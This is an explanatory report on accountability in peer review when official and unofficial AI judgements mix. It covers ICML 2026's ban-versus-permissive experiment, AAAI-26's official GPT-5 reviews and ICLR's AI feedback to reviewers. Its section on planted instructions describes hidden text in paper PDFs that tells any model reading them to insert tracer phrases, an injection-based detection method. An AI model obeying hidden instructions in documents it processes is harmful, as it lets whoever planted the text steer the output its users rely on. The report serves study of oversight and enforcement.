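# Accountability when official and unofficial AI judgements mix in one decision process

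## What are official and unofficial AI judgements, and what does accountability require?

An AI judgement is an assessment of a person or a piece of work that an AI system produces, such as a list of faults in a research paper, a mark for an essay or a ranking of job applicants. It is an *official AI judgement* if the institution in charge approved the system and placed it in the decision process. *Unofficial AI use* is a participant's use of any other model, whether the institution permits it, bans it or has no rule on it. Both can occur in the same case. For example, a conference may attach an AI-written review to a paper while one of the human reviewers privately asks a chatbot what is wrong with the paper. The person deciding on the paper then reads both reviews, but only the first is labelled as AI.

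Most of these systems are language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that produce new text in response to a request. They produce hallucinations, which *Why language models hallucinate*, an article by ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". They can also be manipulated through a *hidden instruction*, text in a document that a person does not see but a language model reads and may follow (a form of prompt injection).

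### Where a model can enter a decision

Peer review, grading, hiring and court work follow roughly the same sequence. Someone submits a paper, exam script, application or legal filing as evidence. One or more people assess it. A final decision-maker weighs the assessments, and the person affected may be able to object or appeal.

The chain of people involved in a decision can be long. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers. Its 17,886 reviewers evaluated the papers and recommended decisions to 1,728 area chairs, senior researchers who weigh the reviews of each paper and make their own recommendation. Above them, 251 senior area chairs discussed borderline papers and helped the four programme chairs make the final decisions.

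People can use a model at any of these steps. An author may use one to write the paper, or may hide an instruction in the paper for someone else's model. A reviewer may ask a model to list the paper's weaknesses. An area chair may have a model summarize four long reviews in a paragraph, and anything the summary omits may then play no part in the decision. Whoever handles the appeal may consult the same model that made the original mistake.

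An official AI judgement can also inform several steps of a decision process. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports on AAAI-26, another large AI conference, whose organisers gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. Area chairs could read the AI review when deciding which papers advanced to a second phase, and authors whose papers advanced could respond to it.

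The label matters because it told people what they were reading. *Undisclosed use* is AI use that nobody revealed to the people relying on the resulting judgement. Who brought the model in and who knew about it are separate questions, so there are four combinations. The two examples marked as hypothetical are invented.

| | Disclosed | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Placed by the institution** | Biswas and colleagues describe one labelled AI review per paper at AAAI-26. | Hypothetical: a university scores essays with a model and tells neither markers nor students. |
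| **Brought in by an individual** | Hypothetical: a reviewer notes in the review that a model polished the English. | Kim and colleagues found that 22.5% of surveyed ICML reviewers under a total ban had used a model anyway. |

Undisclosed AI use can be permitted. In 2026, ICML assigned each reviewer to a policy that either banned language models or allowed limited help from them, and it showed the assignment to the reviewer but not to authors, other reviewers or area chairs. A reviewer could therefore use a model within the rules without the area chair knowing. Such use is still unofficial, because ICML allowed it but did not choose the model or give it a role in the process.

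The 22.5% comes from an anonymous, voluntary survey, so the share among all reviewers may well differ. But concealment is common outside conferences. Kim and colleagues cite a study with 48,340 respondents in which roughly half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy, and more than half said they had hidden their AI use and presented the output as their own.

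### What the model does

A model that corrects a reviewer's grammar and a model that decides the paper is unoriginal raise different worries. It helps to separate five roles:

- editing text, which changes the wording of a judgement somebody has already formed
- explaining a document, which affects what the assessor understands of it
- finding faults, which supplies the reasons for a judgement
- scoring, which turns reasons into a number or grade
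- recommending an outcome.

ICML's permissive policy let reviewers ask a model about background concepts and have it polish their finished text, but not ask it for strengths and weaknesses, an assessment of quality, or a draft. Reviewers could ask a clarifying question about the paper but could not request a summary. AAAI built an official system to list strengths and weaknesses, the same task ICML forbade to reviewers' private models, and the organisers withheld only scores and recommendations.

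Roles are a rough guide, because a model can have a lot of influence without writing much of the text. Ye (2026) points out in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a person may write every sentence of a review after a model has supplied the criteria. Ye is concerned about "unowned judgment", an AI-shaped evaluation that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind. On this view, a reviewer may adopt a model's criticism if they have assessed it independently, agree with it and can defend it. *Judgement ownership* is the ability and willingness to explain, endorse and correct a judgement, whatever tool helped to form it.

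Ye's position paper uses two illustrative cases and leaves open how to verify ownership in a busy process. A reviewer can sincerely believe they checked an objection when they only found it convincing. The obvious test is to ask them about it, which requires someone entitled to ask.

### Accountability as a duty to answer

That standing is central to the definition of accountability that the political scientist Mark Bovens proposed in 2007 in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He defines it as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor must explain to the forum what he or she did and why it was right. The forum can question and judge that explanation, and the actor can face consequences if the verdict is bad. Bovens was writing about European government, where the actor might be a minister and the forum a parliament, but the definition also covers a judge before an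 appeal court or a reviewer before a programme committee.

On Bovens's account, accountability differs from merely handing over information because consequences are possible. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as public embarrassment, and they need not actually follow. *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this institutional mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which is what people praise when they call an official "accountable". The mechanism is easier to check for, since one can look for the forum and see what powers it has.

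ICML's rules fit the definition fairly well. The actor is the reviewer, who answers for the full content of the review regardless of any AI tools used. The forum is the programme chairs. Consequences can extend to desk rejection of the reviewer's own papers, meaning that the organisers reject them without judging their merits. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers desk-rejected 497 papers belonging to 506 reviewers who had broken the rules on language models. All 506 were "reciprocal" reviewers, authors whom the conference required to review.

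But those reviewers were held accountable for breaking a rule about tools, whether or not their AI-assisted objections were correct. Ye observes that detecting a model's involvement reveals little about which parts of a review the reviewer delegated, or whether the reviewer could defend them. A process can be strict about AI use and still hold no one accountable for the quality of the resulting judgement.

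Transparency alone is not enough for accountability either. Bovens treats it as a precondition, because open information does not by itself involve scrutiny by a specific forum. AAAI labelled its AI reviews and saved logs from every stage of their generation, which gave it much of an *audit trail*, a record made during the process that shows which people and systems contributed what, and when. If an author receives a review containing a false statement, accountability also requires a person who must explain the statement and a forum that can demand the explanation.

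### Cause, blame and liability

Accountability is easy to confuse with three related ideas. Suppose a reviewer's private chatbot invents an earlier paper with the same result as the submission. The reviewer pastes the chatbot's objection into the review, and the area chair rejects the submission as unoriginal.

*Causal contribution* concerns what made the outcome happen. The usual test is whether the outcome would have occurred without a given act, and by that test the model's output, the reviewer's pasting and the area chair's reliance may all be causes. The political theorist Dennis Thompson stresses in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that being one cause among many connects a person with an outcome without making that person responsible for all of it.

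*Moral blame* has further conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three that most accounts share: a causal connection, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The reviewer could have looked up the invented paper, so is open to blame. The area chair may have had no reason to be suspicious. The model is a cause, but nobody can sensibly blame it, much as a bullet helps cause a shooting without intending anything.

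*Legal liability* concerns who must compensate or face a penalty under the law. An older version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that people often confuse it with responsibility. The rejected author, for example, may have no legal claim but still be owed an explanation.

A duty to explain also does not depend on guilt. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) notes that an institution may designate someone as accountable because of their position or their ability to give an explanation. The area chair in the example should have to account for the rejection even if the reviewer alone was at fault.

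### Many hands, and a computer among them

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) named the "problem of many hands" in large organisations. Many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson thought the standard remedies, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together, distort the idea of responsibility, and proposed asking instead whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

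The 2017 restatement addresses excuses such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If three reviewers each copy the same false objection from the same model, any of them could argue that the other two reviews would have led to the paper's rejection anyway. If the excuse works for one, it works for all three, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. By that test, each of the three reviews is a cause of the rejection.

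Thompson holds that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's specific error without having foreseen it, if the executive should have known that errors of that kind were probable. After the ICML survey, organisers of a similar conference would struggle to claim that they could not have expected reviewers to ignore a ban. Part of the responsibility therefore lies with whoever has the knowledge and power to redesign the process.

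Bovens describes four ways for a forum to cope with many hands. It can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member on behalf of the whole, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. He considers the individual approach the most adequate morally, but it is also the most demanding because the forum must find out who did what. Holding the organisation to account doesn't require this. For example, a forum can make a conference reconsider a rejection even if nobody learns which chatbot a reviewer consulted, but the careless reviewer may then go unnoticed.

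The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers make all this worse. Cooper and colleagues, with Nissenbaum among them, restate the four barriers to accountability in that argument:

- *Many hands*: companies, teams and components all contribute to a system, so the people nearest the failure may not be those who made the relevant decisions.
- *"Bugs"*: people treat errors as an inevitable feature of software, for which nobody need answer. Hallucinations invite the same treatment.
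- *The computer as scapegoat*: having blamed the machine, people stop looking for the human beings behind it.
- *Ownership without liability*: software companies use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for products they own.

The classic case of unclear responsibility is the Therac-25, a radiation treatment machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and overconfidence all played a part. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she ignored them. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person.

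They did at least know which machine to examine.

### What a mixed process adds

When someone uses a model without disclosing it, an investigator may not know that it was involved. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports interviews on unapproved AI use in critical infrastructure. Practitioners were concerned that because this use is often informal and unlogged, accountability becomes diffuse and errors are hard to attribute. The interviews do not measure how often errors go untraced, but the mechanism is plausible because a complete audit trail of the official system can still omit the chatbot that supplied the decisive objection.

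A decider who doesn't know the sources behind reviews may also give too much weight to their agreement. If three reviews raise the same flaw and two of the reviewers consulted the same model, or a model similar to the one behind the official review, the agreement is weaker evidence than if three people had noticed the flaw separately. The reviews may contain *correlated errors*, mistakes that several judges tend to make together. The area chair could allow for this only if they knew about the overlap.

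People tend to blame whoever or whatever is easiest to blame. This may be the last human in the chain, who can become what researchers call a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for something they barely controlled. It may be the official AI system, simply because it is the one on record. Or it may be someone who was open about using AI. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists were reluctant to discuss their use of AI with colleagues who might see it as laziness or weak editorial rigour. In such a newsroom, a journalist who admits to having a model tidy up a paragraph is easier to accuse than a colleague who delegated the whole judgement and kept quiet.

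## What happened when a conference permitted AI for some reviewers and banned it for others?

ICML 2026 allowed some reviewers to use language models and banned others from doing so. The organisers assigned the rule at random for 1,920 reviewers, so the effect of the rule itself can be measured. They also planted hidden instructions in the papers to catch reviewers who broke the ban, and later surveyed reviewers anonymously about what they had actually done. The evidence on how well the ban worked differs greatly between these sources.

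### Two policies instead of one

ICML 2025 banned reviewers from using language models. Some senior researchers told the organisers of the 2026 conference that total bans were unrealistic. Others warned that reviewers who delegate their work to a model write worse reviews and lose the trust of authors. The organisers then ran two small surveys of past reviewers, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. In the second, which 74 of 500 people answered, about 40% strongly preferred to review under a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to have some help from a model. The organisers decided to offer both a ban and a policy that allowed some help.

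The *conservative policy* prohibited language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling or grammar checkers.

The *permissive policy* let reviewers use AI for help with background concepts and polishing. They could also upload the paper to a "privacy-compliant" model, one that does not train on what users type and limits how long it keeps the data, and use it to look for related work and for overlaps with the paper. They could not ask a model for summaries, assessments, drafts, key points, an outline or questions for the authors.

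Under both policies, ICML expected reviewers to read the whole body of the paper themselves, and anyone who submitted hallucinated content could face discipline.

The organisers found polishing the hardest use to decide on. About 70% of the past reviewers they surveyed said they were likely to use a model for it, and about 40% said that a ban on writing help would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing. But if reviewers are allowed to polish their text with a model, signs of a model in the wording no longer prove that anyone broke a rule. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged this problem before the conference began. They also conceded that they could not realistically enforce parts of the permissive policy, such as the privacy requirement, and would have to trust people.

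### How authors and reviewers chose

The two policies applied to the main track, which received 23,918 of the conference's 24,661 papers. The small separate track for position papers banned AI for all reviewers. In the main track, authors could require the conservative policy, which banned AI, or accept either policy. Those who required the ban had to be willing to follow it in their own reviewing. According to Kim and colleagues, authors required the ban for 7,041 papers (29.4%), although half of survey respondents had said they would.

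The organisers also asked 16,824 reviewers which policy they preferred. Of these, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% the permissive one, and 49.9% would accept either. Area chairs later invited another 486 reviewers, who all had to follow the conservative policy.

Each reviewer then received one policy for all of their papers. Papers under the conservative policy went only to reviewers under that policy, while papers under the permissive policy could have reviewers of both kinds. The ban applied to 63% of reviewers. According to ICML, all of them had either chosen the ban or said they would accept it, and none had asked for the permissive policy.

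About two months after reviewing ended, 9.7% of the reviewers who answered a survey question about their assigned policy said they were unsure which one they had been under, even though the reviewing website had displayed it on their own page and on every paper assigned to them. The review form in ICML's reviewer instructions also required each reviewer to affirm that they had followed their assigned policy and understood the possible penalty.

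### What the random assignment showed

The organisers randomised twice. First, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either policy and randomly switched 10% of them (1,686) to the conservative policy. The other 15,191 stayed under the permissive policy. Comparing the two groups shows whether the policy affects how a paper fares.

They also randomly assigned a policy to each reviewer who would accept either one and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. Of these reviewers, 1,008 were banned from using AI and 912 were allowed limited use. About 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, so Kim and colleagues could compare reviews of the same paper under both policies.

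| Outcome | Papers: conservative vs permissive | Reviewers of the same paper: permissive minus conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% vs 26.5% | (not compared) |
| Mean score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 vs 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 vs 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Length of review in characters | 3,383 vs 3,633 | +199 |
| Area chair's rating of the review, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 vs +0.03 | −0.007 |

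Permitting AI made almost no difference to decisions, scores or confidence. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy in the comparison of papers and about 5.5% longer in the comparison of reviewers.

The two comparisons gave different results on quality. Area chairs rated the reviews of permissive-policy papers 0.08 points higher on a scale adjusted for how strict each area chair was. This small difference halves after adjusting for review length. In an earlier experiment at another conference, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the researchers had lengthened without adding anything useful, so area chairs may partly have been rewarding length. The comparison of reviewers showed no difference in quality, but its margin of error (from −0.112 to +0.097) includes 0.08.

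The disagreement may also arise because switching a paper to the conservative policy changed who could review it. Reviewers who had asked for the permissive policy were no longer eligible. If those reviewers tend to write longer or better reviews, with or without a model, some of the difference between papers would be due to the reviewers rather than the policy. The comparison of reviewers avoids this problem, but it covers only people who had no strong preference.

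The near-zero effects are effects of assigning a policy, which many reviewers did not follow, so they are weaker evidence of what happens when somebody actually uses a model. Kim and colleagues argue that non-compliance cannot be the whole explanation, because the policy did change behaviour. They ran samples of reviews through Pangram, a detector that estimates from the wording alone whether a model wrote a text. Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, against 35.4% among those randomly assigned to limited use. This difference is real but modest, so the average effects of assignment would understate any effect of AI use itself.

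An average such as the acceptance rate can also stay the same while individual decisions change. A model's false objection might get one sound paper rejected, while a model's clear explanation saves another from a reviewer's misreading. The researchers whose paper was rejected would still have a legitimate complaint. The experiment is therefore good evidence that allowing limited AI use did not make this conference noticeably harsher or more lenient, but it cannot show that AI use had no effect on individual decisions.

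The people who ran the conference, including all four programme chairs, also helped to write the study. They had the access such an experiment needs, but they were partly evaluating their own policy.

### The planted instructions

To enforce the ban, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF for any language model reading the file to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of about 170,000. Software then searched the submitted reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

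A dictionary of that size contains more than 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer working without a model is extremely unlikely to use both phrases by coincidence. ICML calculated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the check would wrongly flag any of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban. The chance for any single reviewer is far smaller.

This is much stronger evidence than a result from an AI-text detector, which the organisers did not use to decide whom to punish. But it shows only that a model had processed the paper and influenced the text of the review. The organisers said they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the intentions of the people who submitted them.

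The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, and the organisers deleted those reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews, because more than half of each person's reviews had been flagged.

Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers (authors obliged to review). The organisers desk-rejected the 497 papers for which these people were the designated reviewers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active paper, so this penalty did not apply to them. ICML's first announcement described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, an error the organisers corrected on 26 March 2026.

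For the same breach, one reviewer could therefore have a paper rejected while another only had a review deleted. The penalties also affected people who had broken no rule. Co-authors had their papers rejected, which raises a separate question of fairness. Area chairs lost reviews between the 12 March deadline and the start of discussions with authors on 24 March, and some had to look for replacements. The organisers warned that reviewers whose own papers had just been rejected might stop responding about other people's papers.

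### How many people broke the ban?

There are three measures of how many people broke the ban, and they range from 1.5% to almost half.

| Measure | What it counts | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted phrases | About 53,000 reviews written under the ban | About 1.5% flagged | Misses most kinds of AI use |
| Anonymous survey | 732 reviewers who said they were under the ban | 22.5% reported using a model | Voluntary, and left out people already caught |
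| Pangram | A sample of reviews of papers under the ban | 47.8% not classified as human-written | The detector can be wrong |

Part of the gap arises because the first measure counts reviews and the second counts people. The ban covered 63% of reviewers, or about 11,000 people, and the 506 who were caught make up between 4% and 5% of them. That share is closer to the survey's 22.5%, but still far below it.

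The measures also count different behaviour. ICML says that the planted phrases may catch only "the most egregious and careless uses", in which someone gives the PDF to a model and copies out the answer. A reviewer who used a chatbot to fix the grammar in two of their own sentences also broke the ban and would count in the survey, but the check could not detect this.

The survey was voluntary and fairly small, with 1,486 responses across all roles. The organisers excluded anyone already found to have broken the ban, which lowers the figure. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to admit a breach, even anonymously. Reviewers who had won the conference's Gold award for good reviewing were overrepresented, but correcting for this barely changed the result (23.3%).

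Pangram's figure is the hardest to interpret. It counts reviews labelled "AI-generated" or "mixed" as not human-written, and detectors often misclassify human writing polished by a model as the model's own. The conservative policy also excused inadvertent AI use through grammar checkers, so some reviews labelled "mixed" may have been within the rules.

The 1.5% is best treated as a minimum. The survey alone suggests that the check missed most of the people who broke the ban, although the 47.8% can't be read as the share of reviewers who cheated. Before the conference, the organisers had asked past reviewers how they would behave under a ban they did not want, and concluded that non-compliance would be "non-negligible, but not rampant". They advised treating those answers with great caution.

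The ban still had an effect. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using a model, four times the share under the ban, although many in each group had chosen their policy. Of the reviewers who explained why they had not used a model, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy.

### Limited permission had limits too

The permissive policy allowed only some uses of AI, but Kim and colleagues found that 36.5% of surveyed reviewers under it (155 of 425) had used a model for at least one task it explicitly banned. Almost a quarter had brainstormed feedback or questions with a model. About 16% had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% had it identify strengths or weaknesses, which is close to the main work ICML wanted reviewers to do themselves.

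The rules did not clearly cover some other uses. The most common of these was checking technical correctness, which 40.7% of permissive-policy reviewers reported. ICML allowed clarifying questions and banned delegated criticism, but did not explicitly cover asking a model to check a proof. It is therefore unclear whether a reviewer who confirms an error the model found has delegated the criticism. Nearly 23% had a model expand their notes into full text, which falls between polishing and drafting.

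Respondents who acknowledged that some of their AI use may have been inappropriate commonly blamed too much reviewing, too little time and uncertainty about what was allowed. ICML had planned for five or six papers per reviewer and allowed no reduced loads. These explanations are believable, but they come from people explaining their own conduct, and they do not show that a lighter load would have changed it.

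One reviewer said they did not feel that they completely owned their review, and another said that they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". But 82.6% of those who had used a model said they would stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews. Nobody tested whether they could. An earlier experiment in computer science reviewing found no correlation between reviewers' confidence in their own work and its quality, so the 82.6% figure shows only how willing these reviewers were to answer for their reviews.

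The area chairs received no specific guidance on using models. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 75 had used one for their duties. Among the 72 who described how, almost half used it to edit their writing and almost half to pull together the reviewers' views. Fewer used it to understand papers (16.7%), identify strengths and weaknesses (8.3%) or draft part of their own report (5.6%). Of the area chairs who avoided models and explained why, 30.5% gave policy-related reasons, such as not knowing whether they were allowed to use one.

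One of ICML's stated aims was to respect authors who did not want their papers fed to a language model, so it barred the reviewers of those papers from using one. But an area chair could still put the same paper, or all of its reviews, into a chatbot without breaking any AI rule written for area chairs. The survey does not show how often this happened to papers under the conservative policy.

ICML did not tell area chairs which policy applied to each paper, so they would have struggled to respect the authors' choice in any case. Mao (2026), in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, describes handling 16 papers without this information, and found this confusing. One of the 16 was desk-rejected because of a reviewer's violation. Concealing the policy may at least have kept area chairs from treating some reviews as inferior.

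### The dispute over the check

Some reviewers noticed the planted text early and misunderstood it. In February 2026 a reviewer working under the ban wrote on the Reddit forum r/MachineLearning that every paper in their batch contained hidden instructions. The reviewer had been about to report the first paper, because ICML forbids authors to hide instructions in their submissions, but then checked the others and guessed that the organisers were responsible. On 14 February, two days after reviewing began, ICML added a note that it would not penalise papers whose hidden prompts only tried to detect AI use by reviewers.

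The same thing happened at NeurIPS 2026, another large AI conference, which hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who uploaded them to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the text. He changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it. Auer worries that other reviewers may have made the same mistake without realising it. The NeurIPS organisers have told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers, but that does not help authors whose reviewers said nothing about them.

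The 1 in 10,000 figure covers only the risk of falsely accusing a reviewer. The risk that a reviewer falsely suspects an author deserves more attention than it has had, and it is unclear how many papers were harmed this way.

Auer objects more broadly that a trap presumes bad faith, and that a healthy reviewing culture cannot come from "treating your reviewers as suspects". Sara Atito, an AI researcher who found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed for NeurIPS, says that reviewers get too much of the blame because they are "the visible point of failure". The survey partly supports her view, since many respondents mentioned their workload.

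The ICML organisers also appeal to trust, but they mean authors' trust in reviewers. Authors who required the ban relied on reviewers' promise to follow it, and everyone the organisers punished had made that promise. Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for the check because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-generated text without any effort. Shah was giving his impression of the reaction to his own project. Several survey respondents praised the check, but the survey had excluded the people caught by the check.

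The organisers have the better argument on the charge of bad faith. They had said in December 2025 that they planned to use automated tools to help detect AI use, they relied on specific evidence against specific people, and nobody who had asked for limited use had to accept the ban. A reviewer who followed the ban had very little to fear from the check. The confusion over who had planted the text is a more serious problem, because it put innocent authors at risk, and the organisers' consent argument does not address it.

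In *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (Theory of Computing Report, 2026), Ben Recht attacks both the rule and the method. He calls the check a "sting operation" to enforce an arbitrary policy. The organisers had based the policy on a survey with 74 replies, then assigned it to indifferent reviewers by email. Recht also considers conference reviewing so dysfunctional that little is left to protect.

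The complaint about arbitrariness is partly unfair, since a person who agrees to follow either of two rules is bound by the one they get. But Kim and colleagues report that the same planted phrases turned up in about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews written under the permissive policy, or nearly 1,000 reviews. This was more than the check flagged under the ban, yet the organisers took no action over any of them, because these reviewers were allowed to upload papers and polish their text, and the phrases could have come from that permitted use. Some of the flagged reviewers may still have had a model write the whole review, which the permissive policy also forbade. If so, they went unpunished for what may have been the same conduct that led reviewers under the ban to lose a paper.

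Critics also predict that punishment will change which policy people choose. One, quoted in Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, says that it will "only demotivate all the reviewers", who will avoid the option that bans AI. This is speculation so far, but such a shift would matter because only 16.2% of reviewers actively preferred the ban, while authors required it for 29.4% of papers. ICML could staff those papers because half of its reviewers were willing to accept either rule. If many of them started to insist on the permissive policy, authors who wanted a review without AI might not be able to get one.

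Many of the people surveyed thought that no rule about tools could work, and that conferences should hold reviewers to account for the reviews they sign. A Gold reviewer makes a similar case in *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*. Working under the permissive policy, this reviewer used a model to check whether papers had compared their results fairly with earlier work, and caught problems they would otherwise have missed. One of their own papers also received a review that listed more than twenty numbered weaknesses, some factually wrong, and gave the lowest possible score with the highest possible confidence. The reviewer suspects a model but has no proof, and argues that none should be needed. In their view, area chairs should give such reviews less weight, and conferences should stop inviting people who keep writing them, whatever tools they used.

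ICML's rules already allowed some of this, since a reviewer could face penalties for low-quality work or hallucinated content under either policy. But someone has to read a review closely to find these problems, whereas a search for two phrases can cover tens of thousands of reviews at once.

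## What changes when an official AI review sits beside reviewers who may use AI privately?

At ICML 2026, AI entered the reviews only when reviewers used it. AAAI-26, whose review process ran from August to November 2025, gave each of 22,977 papers an official AI review alongside the human ones. An area chair at such a conference may read two versions of the same model's opinion, one labelled as AI and the other submitted by a reviewer as their own.

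### How AAAI produced its reviews

AAAI-26 received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to assess them. When AAAI (2025) announced its AI review pilot, it promised that the models would not replace any human reviewers, give numerical ratings or make decisions, and that human experts would review everything the models wrote.

The system used GPT-5, a general-purpose OpenAI model that was also available to the public. Biswas and colleagues describe how it worked:

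1. Software converted each PDF into structured text, because the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF.
2. The model examined the paper in five stages, covering its story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check results and mathematics, and search the web for related published work.
3. It combined its findings into a draft review.
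4. It compared the draft with the paper, looked for unsupported claims, and revised it.

The whole run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered.

The system saved logs and intermediate reports from every stage, so people can check whether a final review left out something the model had found. To test the system, the organisers used a model to insert 783 errors into copies of 120 published papers. The final reviews identified 64% of the errors, against 43% for a single request to the same kind of model. For errors about a paper's significance, the specialised stage identified 53%, but the final reviews included only 45%. Someone who had only the final reviews would conclude that the model had missed the other 55%, when it had found some of those errors at the earlier stage.

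The human checks were narrower than the announcement suggests. The organisers ran 30% of the papers through the main stages and inspected the outputs by hand before continuing. After all the reviews were finished, a second model screened them for offensive language, signs of bias, revealed identities and missing sections, and people read the flagged reviews. But the second model did not have the papers, so it could not detect false statements about them.

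The organisers also checked 1,356 citations in 100 randomly chosen reviews. Every cited work existed, and the only error was one wrong venue. This is good evidence that the system rarely invented references, but a real reference may still not support the criticism it is cited for.

### Who could catch a mistake

That left most of the checking to the senior committee members, who weighed the reviews and made recommendations to area chairs. According to AAAI's instructions for reviewers, both groups could see the AI review as soon as it existed. Ordinary reviewers saw it only after submitting their own reviews, so they could not copy from it in their initial reviews. They could later revise their reviews and say that they agreed with the AI, but could not duplicate its content.

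A reviewer who spotted a mistake in the AI review could report it in a comment to the senior committee members. The chairs could then regenerate or remove the review. Authors could also respond to the AI review if their paper reached the second phase.

These safeguards came too late for papers rejected in the first phase, because their authors and reviewers saw the AI review only when the decision came out. If the review contained a false statement, a senior committee member or area chair had to notice it without help from the authors and reviewers, who knew the paper best.

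AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* addresses who is responsible when an AI review is wrong or harmful by stating that humans make all the decisions and that senior committee members must exclude harmful content. This makes people answerable for the decision, but it doesn't require anyone to explain to an author why the AI review contains a false statement. AAAI also did not update the AI review after the author's response, so an author could correct the record only by persuading the humans who read both.

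### What participants thought of the reviews

AAAI invited authors and committee members to rate the AI and human reviews, and received 2,009 responses about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about each review on a scale from −2 to 2, and AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table gives the largest differences in each direction.

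| Criterion | Average rating of AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggested improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggested improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Was thorough | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Made technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
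| Gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. This fits the test with inserted errors, where it did worst on significance.

The respondents chose to take part, so people with strong feelings about AI may be overrepresented. The ratings also measure readers' impressions of the reviews, so an author may credit a review with finding a "technical error" that a specialist would dispute.

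Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, while 49.4% said it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not.

The 13.8% mainly shows that the AI reviews seldom changed minds that were already made up. Of the 1,434 committee responses about AI reviews, only 117 came from senior committee members and 12 from area chairs. The rest came from ordinary reviewers, who had already written their own reviews and, for papers rejected in the first phase, were answering after the decision. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of how much the AI reviews influenced people who had one in front of them while deciding.

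### What AAAI's reviewers could do with their own models

AAAI's general policy allows reviewers to use tools to improve the wording of a review but not to generate its content. It also forbids them from putting any part of a submitted paper into a language model, because the model might disclose it to other users. For the official system, AAAI had an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing.

AAAI thus used a model officially for work that its reviewers were not allowed to give to their own models. The survey included no question about whether reviewers had done so anyway. More than a fifth of surveyed ICML reviewers under a ban admitted using a model, so some AAAI reviewers probably did too. The pilot is good evidence of how people received an official AI review, but not of how often that review sat beside an unofficial one from a similar model.

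### Official AI help inside human reviews

An institution can also give reviewers AI assistance. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) ran in late 2024 for its 2025 conference. The organisers randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 commented on vague criticisms, questions that the paper under review already answered and unprofessional remarks. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the feedback.

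Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group, so the feedback probably raised the revision rate by about 17 percentage points. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 of them with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 cases. All 100 came from reviewers who had taken up most of the suggestions, so the comparison is evidence only about reviewers who engaged with the feedback.

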